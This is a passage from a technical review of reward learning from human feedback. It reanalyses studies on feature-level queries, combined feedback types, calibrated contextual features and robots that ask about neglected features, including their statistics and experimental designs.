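At the end, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers recorded the total time each person took. They then used *t*-tests to compare each of the two larger sets of questions with choices alone. The table gives the reported results. A *t* further from zero means a larger difference relative to the variation between people.

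| Measure | Choices and feature-value answers | All three kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I could accurately communicate the best mushroom." | t = −1.81, p = 0.08 | t = 0.29, p = 0.77 |
| "Describing my preferences was relatively easy." | t = 2.31, p = 0.02 | t = 0.16, p = 0.43 |
| "I was frustrated with providing labels." | t = −3.07, p = 0.01 | t = −0.87, p = 0.19 |
| Total time | t = −1.86, p = 0.03 | t = −0.24, p = 0.41 |

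People who answered every feature-value question found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer than people who only chose. The group that also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly on any measure. Peng and colleagues conclude that their full method does not significantly increase effort.

The signs in the table are consistent with subtracting each larger group's average from the choices-only group's average. If so, the −1.81 in the first row means that people who answered feature-value questions felt better able to communicate which mushroom was best, though the difference wasn't significant. They may have found the questions useful even if they also found them tiresome.

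The paper leaves out some results that would help in judging the burden on participants. It gives no average ratings or times, so "longer" could mean a few seconds or twice as long. It doesn't report the result for the fourth statement, "Choosing the best mushroom was challenging." It also labels the table's second row Q2, the number of the first row's statement, but the wording in the text matches Q3.

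The printed degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data a test has, are wrong for this design. They are 11 for all eight tests, which would suit a paired test on 12 people who had tried both versions. With two separate groups of 12, as used here, the standard test has 22. A variant that allows the groups' answers to vary by different amounts has between 11 and 22, and has 11 only if everyone in one group gives the same answer. Merker and colleagues, who also compared separate groups of 12, report 12.6, 21.3 and 22.0 for three measures.

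The error appears in both the published conference paper and the earlier workshop version. It is probably a misprint, because the p-value of 0.08 for t = −1.81 matches 22 degrees of freedom (0.084) better than 11 (0.098). These p-values are two-tailed, meaning they count differences in either direction, although the paper describes its tests as one-tailed. With 22 degrees of freedom, the time result of t = −1.86 gives a p-value of 0.04 one-tailed but 0.08 two-tailed, so the evidence that feature-value questions took longer is fairly weak.

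### No significant difference among 12 people

The workshop version says that participants felt "equally able" to communicate their preferences. The conference paper changes this to "no significant difference", which is more accurate because, with 12 people per group, a one-tailed test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 30% of the time.

The study was too small to estimate differences in time precisely. The group that gave all three kinds of answer took an estimated 0.1 standard deviations longer than the choices-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 standard deviations faster to 0.94 slower. The group without descriptions took an estimated 0.76 standard deviations longer, which falls inside that interval, so the full method could have taken as long as the version that the paper reports as slower.

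The claim about descriptions depends on a direct test between those two groups, which Peng and colleagues don't report. A rough test can be calculated from the printed values if people's results varied about equally in all three groups. For time, *t* is about 1.6 and the two-tailed p-value is about 0.12. For ease and frustration, *t* is about 2.2 and p about 0.04. This is some evidence that people found the version with descriptions more pleasant than the version without, but not that they finished it sooner. With this many tests on so few people, even the difference in pleasantness could easily be due to chance.

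### How a longer task could seem no harder

The group with the most to do reported no extra difficulty, which is odd. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. That would explain the result if the descriptions had replaced some of the feature-value questions, but according to their account, people answered those questions as well.

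The interface may have worked differently from that account. In Hwang and colleagues' description of the method, people compare only the relevant features. If the third group did this, they would have answered an average of 3.3 feature-value questions per pair instead of six, or about 100 over the study instead of 180. That could explain both their shorter times and their lower frustration, but it would also mean that their task was not the second group's task with a description added.

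Writing the description may also have made the other questions easier. Someone who has just written "smell" knows that the other features hardly matter and can answer quickly. Merker and colleagues found something similar when a robot told people before each comparison which feature it was unsure about. The same 12 people reported a lower workload and found the questions easier with this hint than without it. But the robot supplied the feature in that study, so people had nothing extra to write.

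The groups may have contained different kinds of people. A few slow or irritable participants can shift the average of a 12-person group. Having each person try every version would have avoided this. Peng and colleagues also rejected careless responses, such as blank ones, without saying how many they removed from each group. If the longest version produced the most careless work, the people who remained in that group may have been unusually patient.

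The survey wording also makes the two groups' ratings harder to compare. People who only picked mushrooms had to rate how easy it was to describe their preferences, although they hadn't described any. They may have been rating a different activity from the people who had written 30 descriptions.

### Gain per example, per label and per minute

Peng and colleagues measure efficiency per example by comparing methods after the same number of mushroom pairs. This is the right measure when outputs are scarce or expensive, as when a robot must perform each movement for a person to watch. When people's answers are the main cost, a developer needs to know the gain per label or, better still, per minute of labeling time.

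The same methods can rank differently on these measures. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a program to tell positive words from negative ones. They used human ratings of the words to simulate the answers, and a crowdsourced study to estimate how long each question takes. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

| Question | Seconds per question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
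|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed by far the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Both took much less time than simple labels, so richer questions can be worth the extra time each one takes, even though the gain is smaller per minute than per question.

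In the mushroom study, each person saw 30 pairs. People who only chose gave 30 answers, and people who also answered the feature-value questions gave 210. Comparing the methods on an equal number of answers would therefore give the choices-only method 210 pairs. On this measure, the feature-value questions might do worst where they seem to do best per example, such as when only smell matters. In that case, only about 20 of the 180 feature-value answers would compare two different smells. About 140 of the 210 whole-output choices would involve different smells, although the model would still have to infer that smell was responsible. A description provides that information in one answer.

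The method saves time only if it reduces the number of pairs enough to make up for the longer queries. If choosing a mushroom takes 10 seconds and each feature-value question takes 3, a full query takes 28 seconds, so the method has to reach the same accuracy with fewer than 36% as many pairs.

Extra questions add relatively little time when people have already spent a long time studying the outputs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared long answers from a language model. They took 419 seconds to choose between two answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, which raised the average number of training pairs from 1 to 10.4.

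CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting these pairs. They rated the trained models on an Elo scale, which turns head-to-head results into scores. In human judges' comparisons, the model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465 and the one trained on all the rewrites scored 1634. A model trained on the rewrites but with no more pairs than the first still scored 1620, so the content of the new pairs seems to have mattered much more than their number.

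In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to watch replays of their own work and explain their judgements aloud. These explanations helped a language model more than click records did in predicting an annotator's other judgements, but they took more effort to collect. Naming a relevant feature is a much smaller task, but a mushroom also takes less time to examine than a long answer, so the 9% increase may not apply to foraging. Peng and colleagues recorded how long each participant took, so they could have plotted each group's accuracy against minutes spent instead of pairs seen.

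## Six kinds of simulated feedback compared in ten control tasks

Choosing a mushroom takes one decision based on a few features, whereas a simulated robot moves for hundreds of steps, each with its own joint angles, speeds and forces. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback on control tasks like the robot's. The two kinds meant to describe features generally trained the best agents. However, a program supplied all the feedback, and none of its comparisons isolated a single feature.

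### The six kinds

Most of the feedback concerns segments, which are stretches of movement up to 50 steps long.

| Kind | What the annotator gives | How the program produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Divides the range of segment rewards into ten equal bands |
| Comparison | A choice between two segments | Picks the one with the higher true reward, leaving out near ties |
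| Correction | A better version of a given segment | Restarts expert agents from the segment's first state and keeps the best result if it earns more |
| Demonstration | An example of good behaviour | Uses the same expert movements without the originals |
| Description | A number for a group of similar moments | Averages the true reward over the group |
| Descriptive preference | A choice between two such groups | Picks the group with the higher average |

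A description here is a number, unlike the relevance descriptions in the mushroom study, which people gave in words. Metz and colleagues generated these descriptions automatically by clustering. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an earlier paper on collecting feedback through an interface, defines descriptive feedback more loosely, as a qualitative judgement about features. It suggests that a reward model could treat such a judgement as a constraint that the presence of certain features should raise the predicted reward.

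### How clusters become preferences

The program makes descriptive preferences in four steps:

1. Record agents at various stages of training and cut the recordings into 10,000 segments. This gives up to 500,000 moments, each consisting of a state and the action the agent took in it.
2. Join each state and action into one list of numbers, and sort the lists into 10,000 clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups points lying close together.
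3. Average the states, actions and true rewards within each cluster.
4. Draw two clusters at random and label the one with the higher average reward as preferred.

A cluster contains about 50 moments on average. Suppose the moments in one cluster earn an average reward of 1.8 and those in another earn 0.9. The descriptions train the reward model to reproduce both numbers, whereas the descriptive preference records only that the first cluster is better.

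Asking for a descriptive preference is very different from asking whether someone prefers one speed to another. Two clusters can differ in speed, posture and every joint force at once, so the label doesn't show which difference mattered. A descriptive preference is in effect a whole-output comparison in which each output lasts a single step, so the success of descriptive preferences is little evidence for feature-value comparisons.

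The formal definition allows a choice between any two sets of states, not just the clusters, so the sets could be "all fast moments" and "all slow moments". But comparing their average rewards would still not isolate speed. If the robot was mostly upright when it moved fast, the effect of its upright posture would be attributed to speed.

### Two losses and one kind of network

Ratings and descriptions are numbers, so Metz and colleagues train on the squared error:

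$$L_{\text{number}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_i - \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is the label and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ is the learned reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The inner sum runs over the steps of the segment and has only one term for a description.

The other four kinds use the usual Bradley–Terry error, with each option's reward summed over its steps in the same way. A correction counts as preferred to the original segment, and a demonstration counts as preferred to random behaviour.

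Each kind of feedback trains its own network. The network has six layers, with 256 units per layer in the robot-movement tasks. Unlike the mushroom model, this network has no separate predictor for each feature. It can learn interactions between features, but no part of it represents a preference about a single feature.

Six of the ten tasks involve robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid. The other four are a sweeping task for a robot arm and three driving tasks (highway, merging and roundabout). For each task, the researchers made five datasets of 10,000 segments or clusters. They trained new agents on the learned rewards and scored the agents on the true reward.

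### Which feedback trained the best agents

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

Metz and colleagues plot the agents' scores as curves and tabulate only the experts' scores. The four HalfCheetah experts scored between 5,095 and 5,550, while the Walker2d experts ranged from 3,717 to 5,860, so "matching the expert" is a much less precise standard in Walker2d.

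Descriptions have an advantage partly because each label is an average of the true reward, so a network trained on 10,000 such labels learns the true reward function almost directly. Descriptive preferences are fairer to compare with ordinary comparisons, since both give only the order of two options and use the Bradley–Terry loss.

Even so, ordinary comparisons have a disadvantage. When a person prefers one 50-step segment to another, the loss pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred segment equally, including any stumble, so the model needs many other comparisons to work out which steps were good. With a descriptive preference, the loss applies the whole increase to a single averaged step.

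A preliminary trial suggests that this difference matters. In an older version of HalfCheetah, the researchers used single-step labels for every kind of feedback they tested. With ensembles of networks, comparisons and descriptions both produced agents as good as those trained on the true reward. The trial covered only one task with four runs, but the result is what one would expect if much of the advantage came from labelling single steps. The main experiments did not include comparisons between single moments without clustering, which would have separated the effects of segment length and averaging.

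### Adding noise to the labels

The results so far used error-free answers. Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the rewards from which the program derives its labels. The noise level is the standard deviation of these errors as a share of the full range of rewards, and the noisy rewards are kept within that range. At a noise level of 0.5, the program would mislabel two segments about 44% of the time if their rewards were near the middle of the range and differed by a fifth of the range. For demonstrations, the researchers added the noise to the states and actions instead.

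Noise affected descriptions the least. It had a large effect on agents trained on descriptions in only one task, Swimmer, and these agents sometimes did better with noise than without. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward also fell less for descriptions than for ratings or comparisons. Moderate noise sometimes improved agents trained on corrections too. Metz and colleagues suggest that moderate noise mainly disrupts the labels of similar pairs, so the model learns more from clearer differences.

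The way the program adds noise may favour descriptions. Each cluster gets its own random error, so a network that fits a smooth reward to thousands of neighbouring clusters can average out much of the noise. But a person who misjudges one crouching posture would probably misjudge similar ones in the same way, and averaging would not remove that error.

### Accurate rewards and good agents

Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward followed the true one on separate data. In the MuJoCo tasks, the correlation was high for most kinds of feedback but lower for demonstrations and corrections. But the correlation did not predict how well agents performed. In Ant, agents fell short even though the learned rewards were highly correlated with the true one. In Humanoid, they came close to the experts despite lower correlations, particularly with demonstrations.

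This is possible because agents maximise total reward, while the correlation compares rewards step by step. Suppose the true rewards for three steps are 0, 0 and 3, and the learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Their correlation is −0.87, but both sets add up to 3. If the totals agree for every possible route, the best route is the same under both rewards. The correlation also covers only recorded behaviour, so it can miss errors like the spoon-feeding robot's.

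The link between accuracy and performance is weak in language models too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore mistakes that were unlikely to matter.

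Shang and colleagues prove that some reward model errors can speed up learning. If a language model often writes mediocre answers and hardly ever writes excellent ones, training on an accurate reward can make it favour the mediocre answers, and its progress may stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answers low scores prevents this.

How widely a reward model spreads its scores also affects how well it trains a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the higher level can train a language model much more slowly than one at the lower level, because it gives very similar scores to the outputs the language model initially produces. A feature question that makes a reward model more accurate may therefore not lead to a better agent. The mushroom and flight experiments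 measured only the accuracy of the reward.

### Averaging finished reward models

To combine all six kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues averaged the outputs of the six finished reward models. The outputs were on different scales, so the researchers first standardised each one by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. In a second version, they gave more weight to models that seemed more certain:

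$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}.$$

Each reward model contains four overlapping sub-networks. The average of their predictions is $\mu_i$, and the standard deviation is $\sigma_i$. The weighting helps only if the sub-networks tend to be right when they agree.

In HalfCheetah, the combined reward matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. Metz and colleagues say that selected combinations outperform the full set, but their evidence is indirect because it comes from the preliminary HalfCheetah trial, which never tested all six kinds together. That trial tested groups of two, three and four drawn from five kinds, leaving out descriptive preferences.

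In that trial, every pair of feedback kinds that left out corrections, the weakest kind, did better than either kind alone. Groups of three without corrections also did well, while a group of four that included them did relatively poorly. Leaving out the weakest kind seems sensible, but the researchers could identify it because they knew the true reward. A developer working with real users would need another way to find it.

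### Why joint training can do better

Averaging finished models can lose information that a joint loss, like the one in the mushroom study, would use. Suppose one model learns from choices that green and light are worth 2 points together, and splits the points evenly between them. A second model learns from ratings that light is worth −0.2 points, and learns nothing about colour. A single model trained on both sets of answers can fit them exactly by giving green 2.2 points and light −0.2, which makes green worth 11 times as much as heaviness.

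If half the mushrooms are green and half are light, independently of each other, averaging the standardised models gives 0.71 for green and −0.29 for light. Green is now worth only 2.4 times as much as heaviness. The result would be the same if the second model had learned a value of −3 points for light, because standardising removes the scale of its scores.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches experimentally. They trained one reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor halts a movement that is going badly. The less probable an answer is under the model, the more it adds to the loss, so the developer doesn't have to weight each kind of feedback by hand. The table gives the agents' scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible.

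| Task | Averaging separate models | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Joint training also performed well when Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of feedback. On the sparse and cliff grids, it kept at least 90% of its performance with corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% with corrupted demonstrations.

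Some of the benefit of combining several kinds of feedback came from having more labels. The joint model used 385 labels on each grid. When it was limited to 64 labels, its scores fell to between 46 and 62, and a single informative kind of feedback often did better. In the other control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind. These experiments used simulated answers and included no descriptive feedback, so they are stronger evidence for joint training in general than for adding feature questions.

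### Could people give these labels?

People don't judge movements as consistently as the program does. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated movements and often gave different scores to ones with similar true rewards. Agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. People may also want something different from the programmed reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the movement with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

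For descriptive feedback, Metz and colleagues cite a method that Zhang, Carroll and colleagues tried with a real person in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022). The interface shows 2,000 states as points on a map, with similar states close together. The user hovers over points to see pictures of the robot, draws loops around groups that look equally good, and ranks the groups. Each ranking gives the reward model many comparisons between single states.

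In mostly simulated tests, ranking clusters (descriptive preferences) matched the performance of comparing individual states with about 40% of the human time in one task and about 14% in another. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a numerical reward for each cluster (descriptions), but found this difficult for a person. Descriptive preferences therefore seem more realistic, even though both methods did well in simulation.

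The amount of work also differs greatly. A user of the map ranks a few large groups at a time, while Metz and colleagues' program labelled 10,000 small clusters. Zhang and colleagues allowed three seconds for comparing two states, and at that rate 10,000 comparisons would take more than eight hours. The averaged states could also be hard to judge, since the average of several postures may be a posture the robot can't adopt.

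Single states are unsuitable for some tasks. A still picture doesn't show how fast the HalfCheetah robot is running, so Zhang and colleagues changed its goal from running forward to standing on its head, which a person can recognise in one picture.

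## Robots that ask about one feature at a time

An additive reward gives each feature a fixed importance, which works badly for a kitchen robot. The distance between its hand and the stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. Someone asked to choose between 10 cm and 50 cm from the stove therefore can't answer without knowing how hot the stove is.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) ask about one feature at a time but show the person the whole scene. They argue that context mostly changes how much a feature matters, while the preference behind it stays the same. For example, a person who puts safety before speed does so whether the stove is on or off. Their method therefore first learns how context affects each feature, then learns the trade-offs between features.

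### One feature, two scenes

In what Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call a contextual feature query, a person sees two states, each a snapshot of the robot arm and the objects around it. The question is "In which state does the robot better respect the feature of stove distance", given the context. The person picks one state or answers that the two are equal.

A comparison of how well a robot "respects" the stove is per-dimension, but it leaves more room for taste than a question about which picture has more detail. People differ about how far the robot should stay from the stove at each level of heat.

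For their simulations, the researchers wrote such a rule themselves. Distance $d$ and heat $h$ both run from 0 to 1. If the stove is off, every distance scores 1. If it is on, the score is $(d+1)^2 + 2(h-1)^2 - 3$, limited to the range 0 to 1. The table shows some of the scores.

| Stove | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barely on (h = 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
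| Medium (h = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Highest (h = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

A hand at a distance of 0.5 from a barely warm stove scores 0.87, and a hand at a distance of 0.8 from a very hot stove scores 0.24. A simulated person following this rule picks the first state, even though the hand is closer to the stove in that state.

### Learning a calibrated feature

A calibrated feature is a small neural network that turns the raw value of a feature into a score like those in the table. Its input is the raw value and the full state, 23 numbers that describe the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two contextual quantities such as heat and weight. Nobody labels any of these as context, so the network has to learn from the answers that heat affects the score for stove distance and that the weight of the load doesn't. This is a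 version of the grouped term that Braziunas and Boutilier use for interacting features, except that the developer doesn't have to specify the group.

Each feature has its own network and its own answers. Write $g$ for the gap between the network's scores for the two states, with the preferred state first. The loss for one feature is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{preferred}} -\log\sigma(g) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-g)\big]\Big),$$

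where $N$ is the number of answers. The first sum is the Bradley–Terry error. The second is the half-win, half-loss treatment of ties. The researchers also add a small penalty on large scores.

The "equal" answers show where a feature stops mattering, and the researchers gave them more influence by setting the weight on them, $\lambda$, to 10. Suppose the network gives two positions near a cold stove scores that differ by 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, an "equal" answer would pull the scores together with a gradient of 0.10, while a preference for the higher-scoring state would push them apart with a gradient of 0.40. With $\lambda = 10$, the pull rises to 0.99.

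### Two stages instead of one loss

In the second stage, the person compares whole states and says which they prefer overall. The calibrated features stay frozen, and the reward is their weighted sum. With three features, the robot has only three weights left to learn, so a handful of comparisons can narrow them down considerably.

Because the features are frozen, overall choices change only the weights. This avoids a problem with the joint loss in the mushroom study, where an overall choice could push the score for "light" in the wrong direction. The developer also doesn't have to decide how much each kind of answer should influence the feature scores. A feature that doesn't depend on context needs no questions. For a new task, a person can keep the calibrated features and learn new weights.

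But the second stage can't correct mistakes from the first. The spacing of the scores is especially likely to be wrong, because comparisons within one feature mainly reveal order. Suppose a person weights stove distance and distance from people equally, and the true stove scores of three states are 0, 0.2 and 1. The network has learned 0, 0.7 and 1, which are in the right order but wrongly spaced. The table shows two choices between states, with the learned stove scores in brackets.

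| Choice | Preferred state | Rejected state |
|---|---|---|
| First | Stove 1 (1), people 0 | Stove 0.2 (0.7), people 0.7 |
| Second | Stove 0 (0), people 0.7 | Stove 0.2 (0.7), people 0.4 |

The learned scores give the right first choice only if the weight on people is less than 0.43 times the weight on the stove, and the right second choice only if it is more than 2.3 times the weight on the stove. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. A joint loss could use the overall choices to lower the middle stove score.

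When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let the overall choices adjust the calibrated features, accuracy fell, particularly when there were few choices. But the loss no longer included the feature answers, so nothing kept the features calibrated. The experiment supports freezing the features over adjusting them this way, but it doesn't show how well a joint loss would have done.

### Three simulated robot tasks

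The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Each task had three features, which for the utensil were its distance from the stove, its distance from a person and how directly it pointed at that person.

The rival methods also had two stages, but used overall comparisons in both. *JointPref* trained one shared network on the choices of 10, 25 or 50 simulated people with different weights, then adapted it to a new person. *SinglePref* trained its network on one simulated person who weighted all features equally, then adapted it in the same way. Every method received 100 preliminary answers when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. The researchers then gave each method a few overall comparisons from each of ten new simulated people and measured how often it predicted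 their choices between unseen states.

The table shows accuracy after five of these comparisons. The figures for one context-dependent feature are averages over the three versions of each task.

| Task | One feature depends on context: calibrated features | Best rival | All three depend on context: calibrated features | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.0% | 66.0% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | 77.5% | 66.8% | 80.7% | 71.4% |
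| Utensil | 82.8% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 75.4% |

The calibrated features did better in every version, and the gaps were similar after ten comparisons. The gaps narrowed when all three features depended on context. Part of the narrowing probably comes from the rival methods having more data, since their preliminary answers rose from 100 to 300 while each calibrated feature had 100 answers in both experiments.

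In the experiment with one context-dependent feature, the method also started with more information than the methods it was compared with. The researchers specified which feature depended on context and supplied the correct values of the other two, so all 100 answers were used to learn the remaining feature. The other methods had to infer all of this from overall choices. A developer who knows which feature is affected should use that knowledge, but the gain in this experiment isn't due to the form of the question alone.

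### What the headline gains count

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report "up to 15% better performance" with five to ten comparisons. The 15% is in percentage points and is the largest of 24 differences, 80.2% against 65.3% on one version of the block task. The average difference was about 10 points.

They also report needing 10 times fewer preference queries than the rivals for the same accuracy, counting only the overall comparisons in the second stage. Suppose each method starts with 300 preliminary answers, and then the new method needs 10 overall comparisons per task while a rival needs 100. For one new task, the totals are 310 and 400, a saving of less than a quarter. For 20 tasks, they are 500 and 2,300, and the ratio approaches ten only as the number of tasks grows. The saving therefore matters most to someone who will teach the same robot many tasks in the same kitchen.

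For a person with only one task, the natural alternative is to use all 310 questions for overall comparisons on that task. None of the competing methods did this, because their preliminary answers came from simulated people with other weights.

The accuracy measure also mixes the ability to compare robot positions with the ability to compare levels of heat or weight. The researchers drew test pairs at random, so the two states usually differed in heat or weight as well as in the robot's position. A robot at work can't turn the stove down, so it has to choose among positions at the current heat. Accuracy on pairs with the same heat and weight would have measured that ability more directly.

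### Twelve people and two features

In the user study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught a simulated robot carrying a utensil how far to stay from a stove and from a person. Each answered 100 contextual feature queries per feature, after 50 for practice. The estimated time in the instructions was 8 to 10 minutes for 100 queries, or about 5 to 6 seconds each.

The researchers trained three versions of a calibrated feature for each person, using their first 25 answers, their first 50 and all 100. They then showed the person these versions and the raw feature, unlabelled, as clouds of coloured points around the robot. Participants rated how well each of the four captured their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked them.

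| Answers used | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw feature) | 12.3 | 3.29 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.79 |

Every trained version received significantly higher ratings than the raw feature, and training on 50 answers was significantly better than training on 25. Increasing the number from 50 to 100 added little. For stove distance, the average rating was 22.58 with either number, and the version trained on 50 ranked slightly higher. The researchers say their hypothesis that more answers would produce a better match was partially supported.

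The raw feature is a weak baseline because it ignores context entirely, so any version that kept sharper utensils further away would probably have beaten it. A calibrated feature trained on someone else's answers would have been a better test of personal teaching. The study also covered only the first stage, in which participants judged pictures of single features. They never taught the trade-offs between features or saw a robot act on the result.

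Before answering, each of the 12 people described in a sentence or two how context should affect the distance. For distance from a person, six said that sharper utensils should stay further away. Two more treated spoons and spatulas as equally sharp, and the other four each had their own rule, such as a safety zone that no utensil may enter. For the stove, seven shared a rule and five each had their own. One wanted the robot to stay outside a fixed circle whatever it was carrying, and another made an exception when the robot held a spatula.

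These differences are an argument against giving everyone the same calibrated features, though the count may overstate the variety. A single reviewer grouped the descriptions and separated the more detailed ones, so two people who wanted the same thing could be put in different groups if one described it in more detail.

### A stove that is never quite off

In the simulations, the calibrated features failed in the case that motivated them, still giving different scores to different distances when the stove was off or the cup was empty. When the cup was full, the scores for distance from the laptop fell to low values almost everywhere, whereas the correct scores rise at the edge of the robot's reach.

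Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which can miss small but important regions of a continuous space. Their rules for the simulated people make the problem worse. The stove rule gives every distance a score of 1 when the heat is exactly zero, but at the slightest warmth a hand right above the stove scores close to 0. A heat value picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly zero, so the simulated people were hardly ever asked about a stove that was off. The rules for the cup have a similar jump when the cup is empty.

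The researchers saw no such failures in the user study, which used a few fixed settings, including a stove that was off. This suggests including special cases on purpose as a simple precaution. The researchers themselves propose choosing queries actively, creating extra training data or collecting many answers within one important context.

### Finding the feature a teacher neglected

With contextual feature queries, the developer or the user decides which features to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) train a robot on demonstrations, in which a person guides its arm through the task by hand. They try to detect where these data are weakest and then tell the person.

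Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. To describe this, the researchers give each feature $i$ a level of attention $\beta_i$ as well as an importance $\theta_i$. The probability that the person demonstrates a movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the feature's total over the movement. Attention and importance appear only as a product. A feature that matters greatly but gets a tenth of the attention produces the same demonstrations as one that matters a tenth as much and gets full attention, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

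The method looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next:

1. Simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features, and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.
2. Use a language model to discard features that are unlikely to matter, such as distance from an apple.
3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the person's demonstrations.
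4. Name those features to the person and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Learn one reward from both sets, relying on the new demonstrations for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

In simulation, this led to better rewards than asking about random features, no matter which of four features the first ten demonstrations had neglected. When they had neglected two features, the advantage depended on which two. When they had neglected only the cup's height above the table, the robot did well even before any new demonstrations, because movements that satisfied the other three features usually kept the cup low.

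### What changed when the robot named the feature

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in three conditions. In the first, they were only asked to show the movement. In the second, the robot first performed what it had learned so far. In the third, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop. An experimenter read the requests aloud, and the named feature was always the right one.

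The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the full range. This share rose by 0.021 after demonstrations with a named feature, but fell by 0.018 after unguided demonstrations and by 0.016 after the robot's own performance. The difference was significant, which supported the first hypothesis. The results did not support the other two. Naming the feature did not significantly lower workload (25.6 out of 100, compared with 28.1 and 28.3 in the other two conditions). Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

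Most of the measured gain came from how the learner used the demonstrations. The researchers used the weighting in step 5 only in the named-feature condition, because they knew what people were attending to only in that condition. Without the weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the result by 0.017, about as much as the unguided ones. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming a feature therefore helped largely by justifying an assumption about what the person was attending to.

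People did respond to the hint. In the published version, Merker and colleagues report that when the feature was named, participants said they had emphasised it in 23 of 24 tasks, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot, they said they had emphasised the right feature in 15 of 24 tasks, fewer than the 20 of 24 with no guidance, so a robot's mistakes evidently don't make it obvious which feature is to blame.

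But the average distance from the named object hardly changed, while the spread between people grew from 0.022 to 0.099 in one task and from 0.062 to 0.137 in the other. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer. Others moved as far away as they could. Participants knew which feature the robot needed to learn about, but they had to guess what demonstration would help.

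### Naming a feature before a comparison

Choosing between two ready-made movements removes some of that guesswork. In their later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues diagnose neglected features in the same way but then use whole-output comparisons.

The first is to correct the learner's starting belief about the weights. The corrected belief, which the researchers call an informed prior, keeps what the learner inferred from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The learner then picks pairs by information gain, the measure that Bıyık and colleagues recommended. Because it is now most uncertain about the neglected features, it tends to pick pairs that differ on them.

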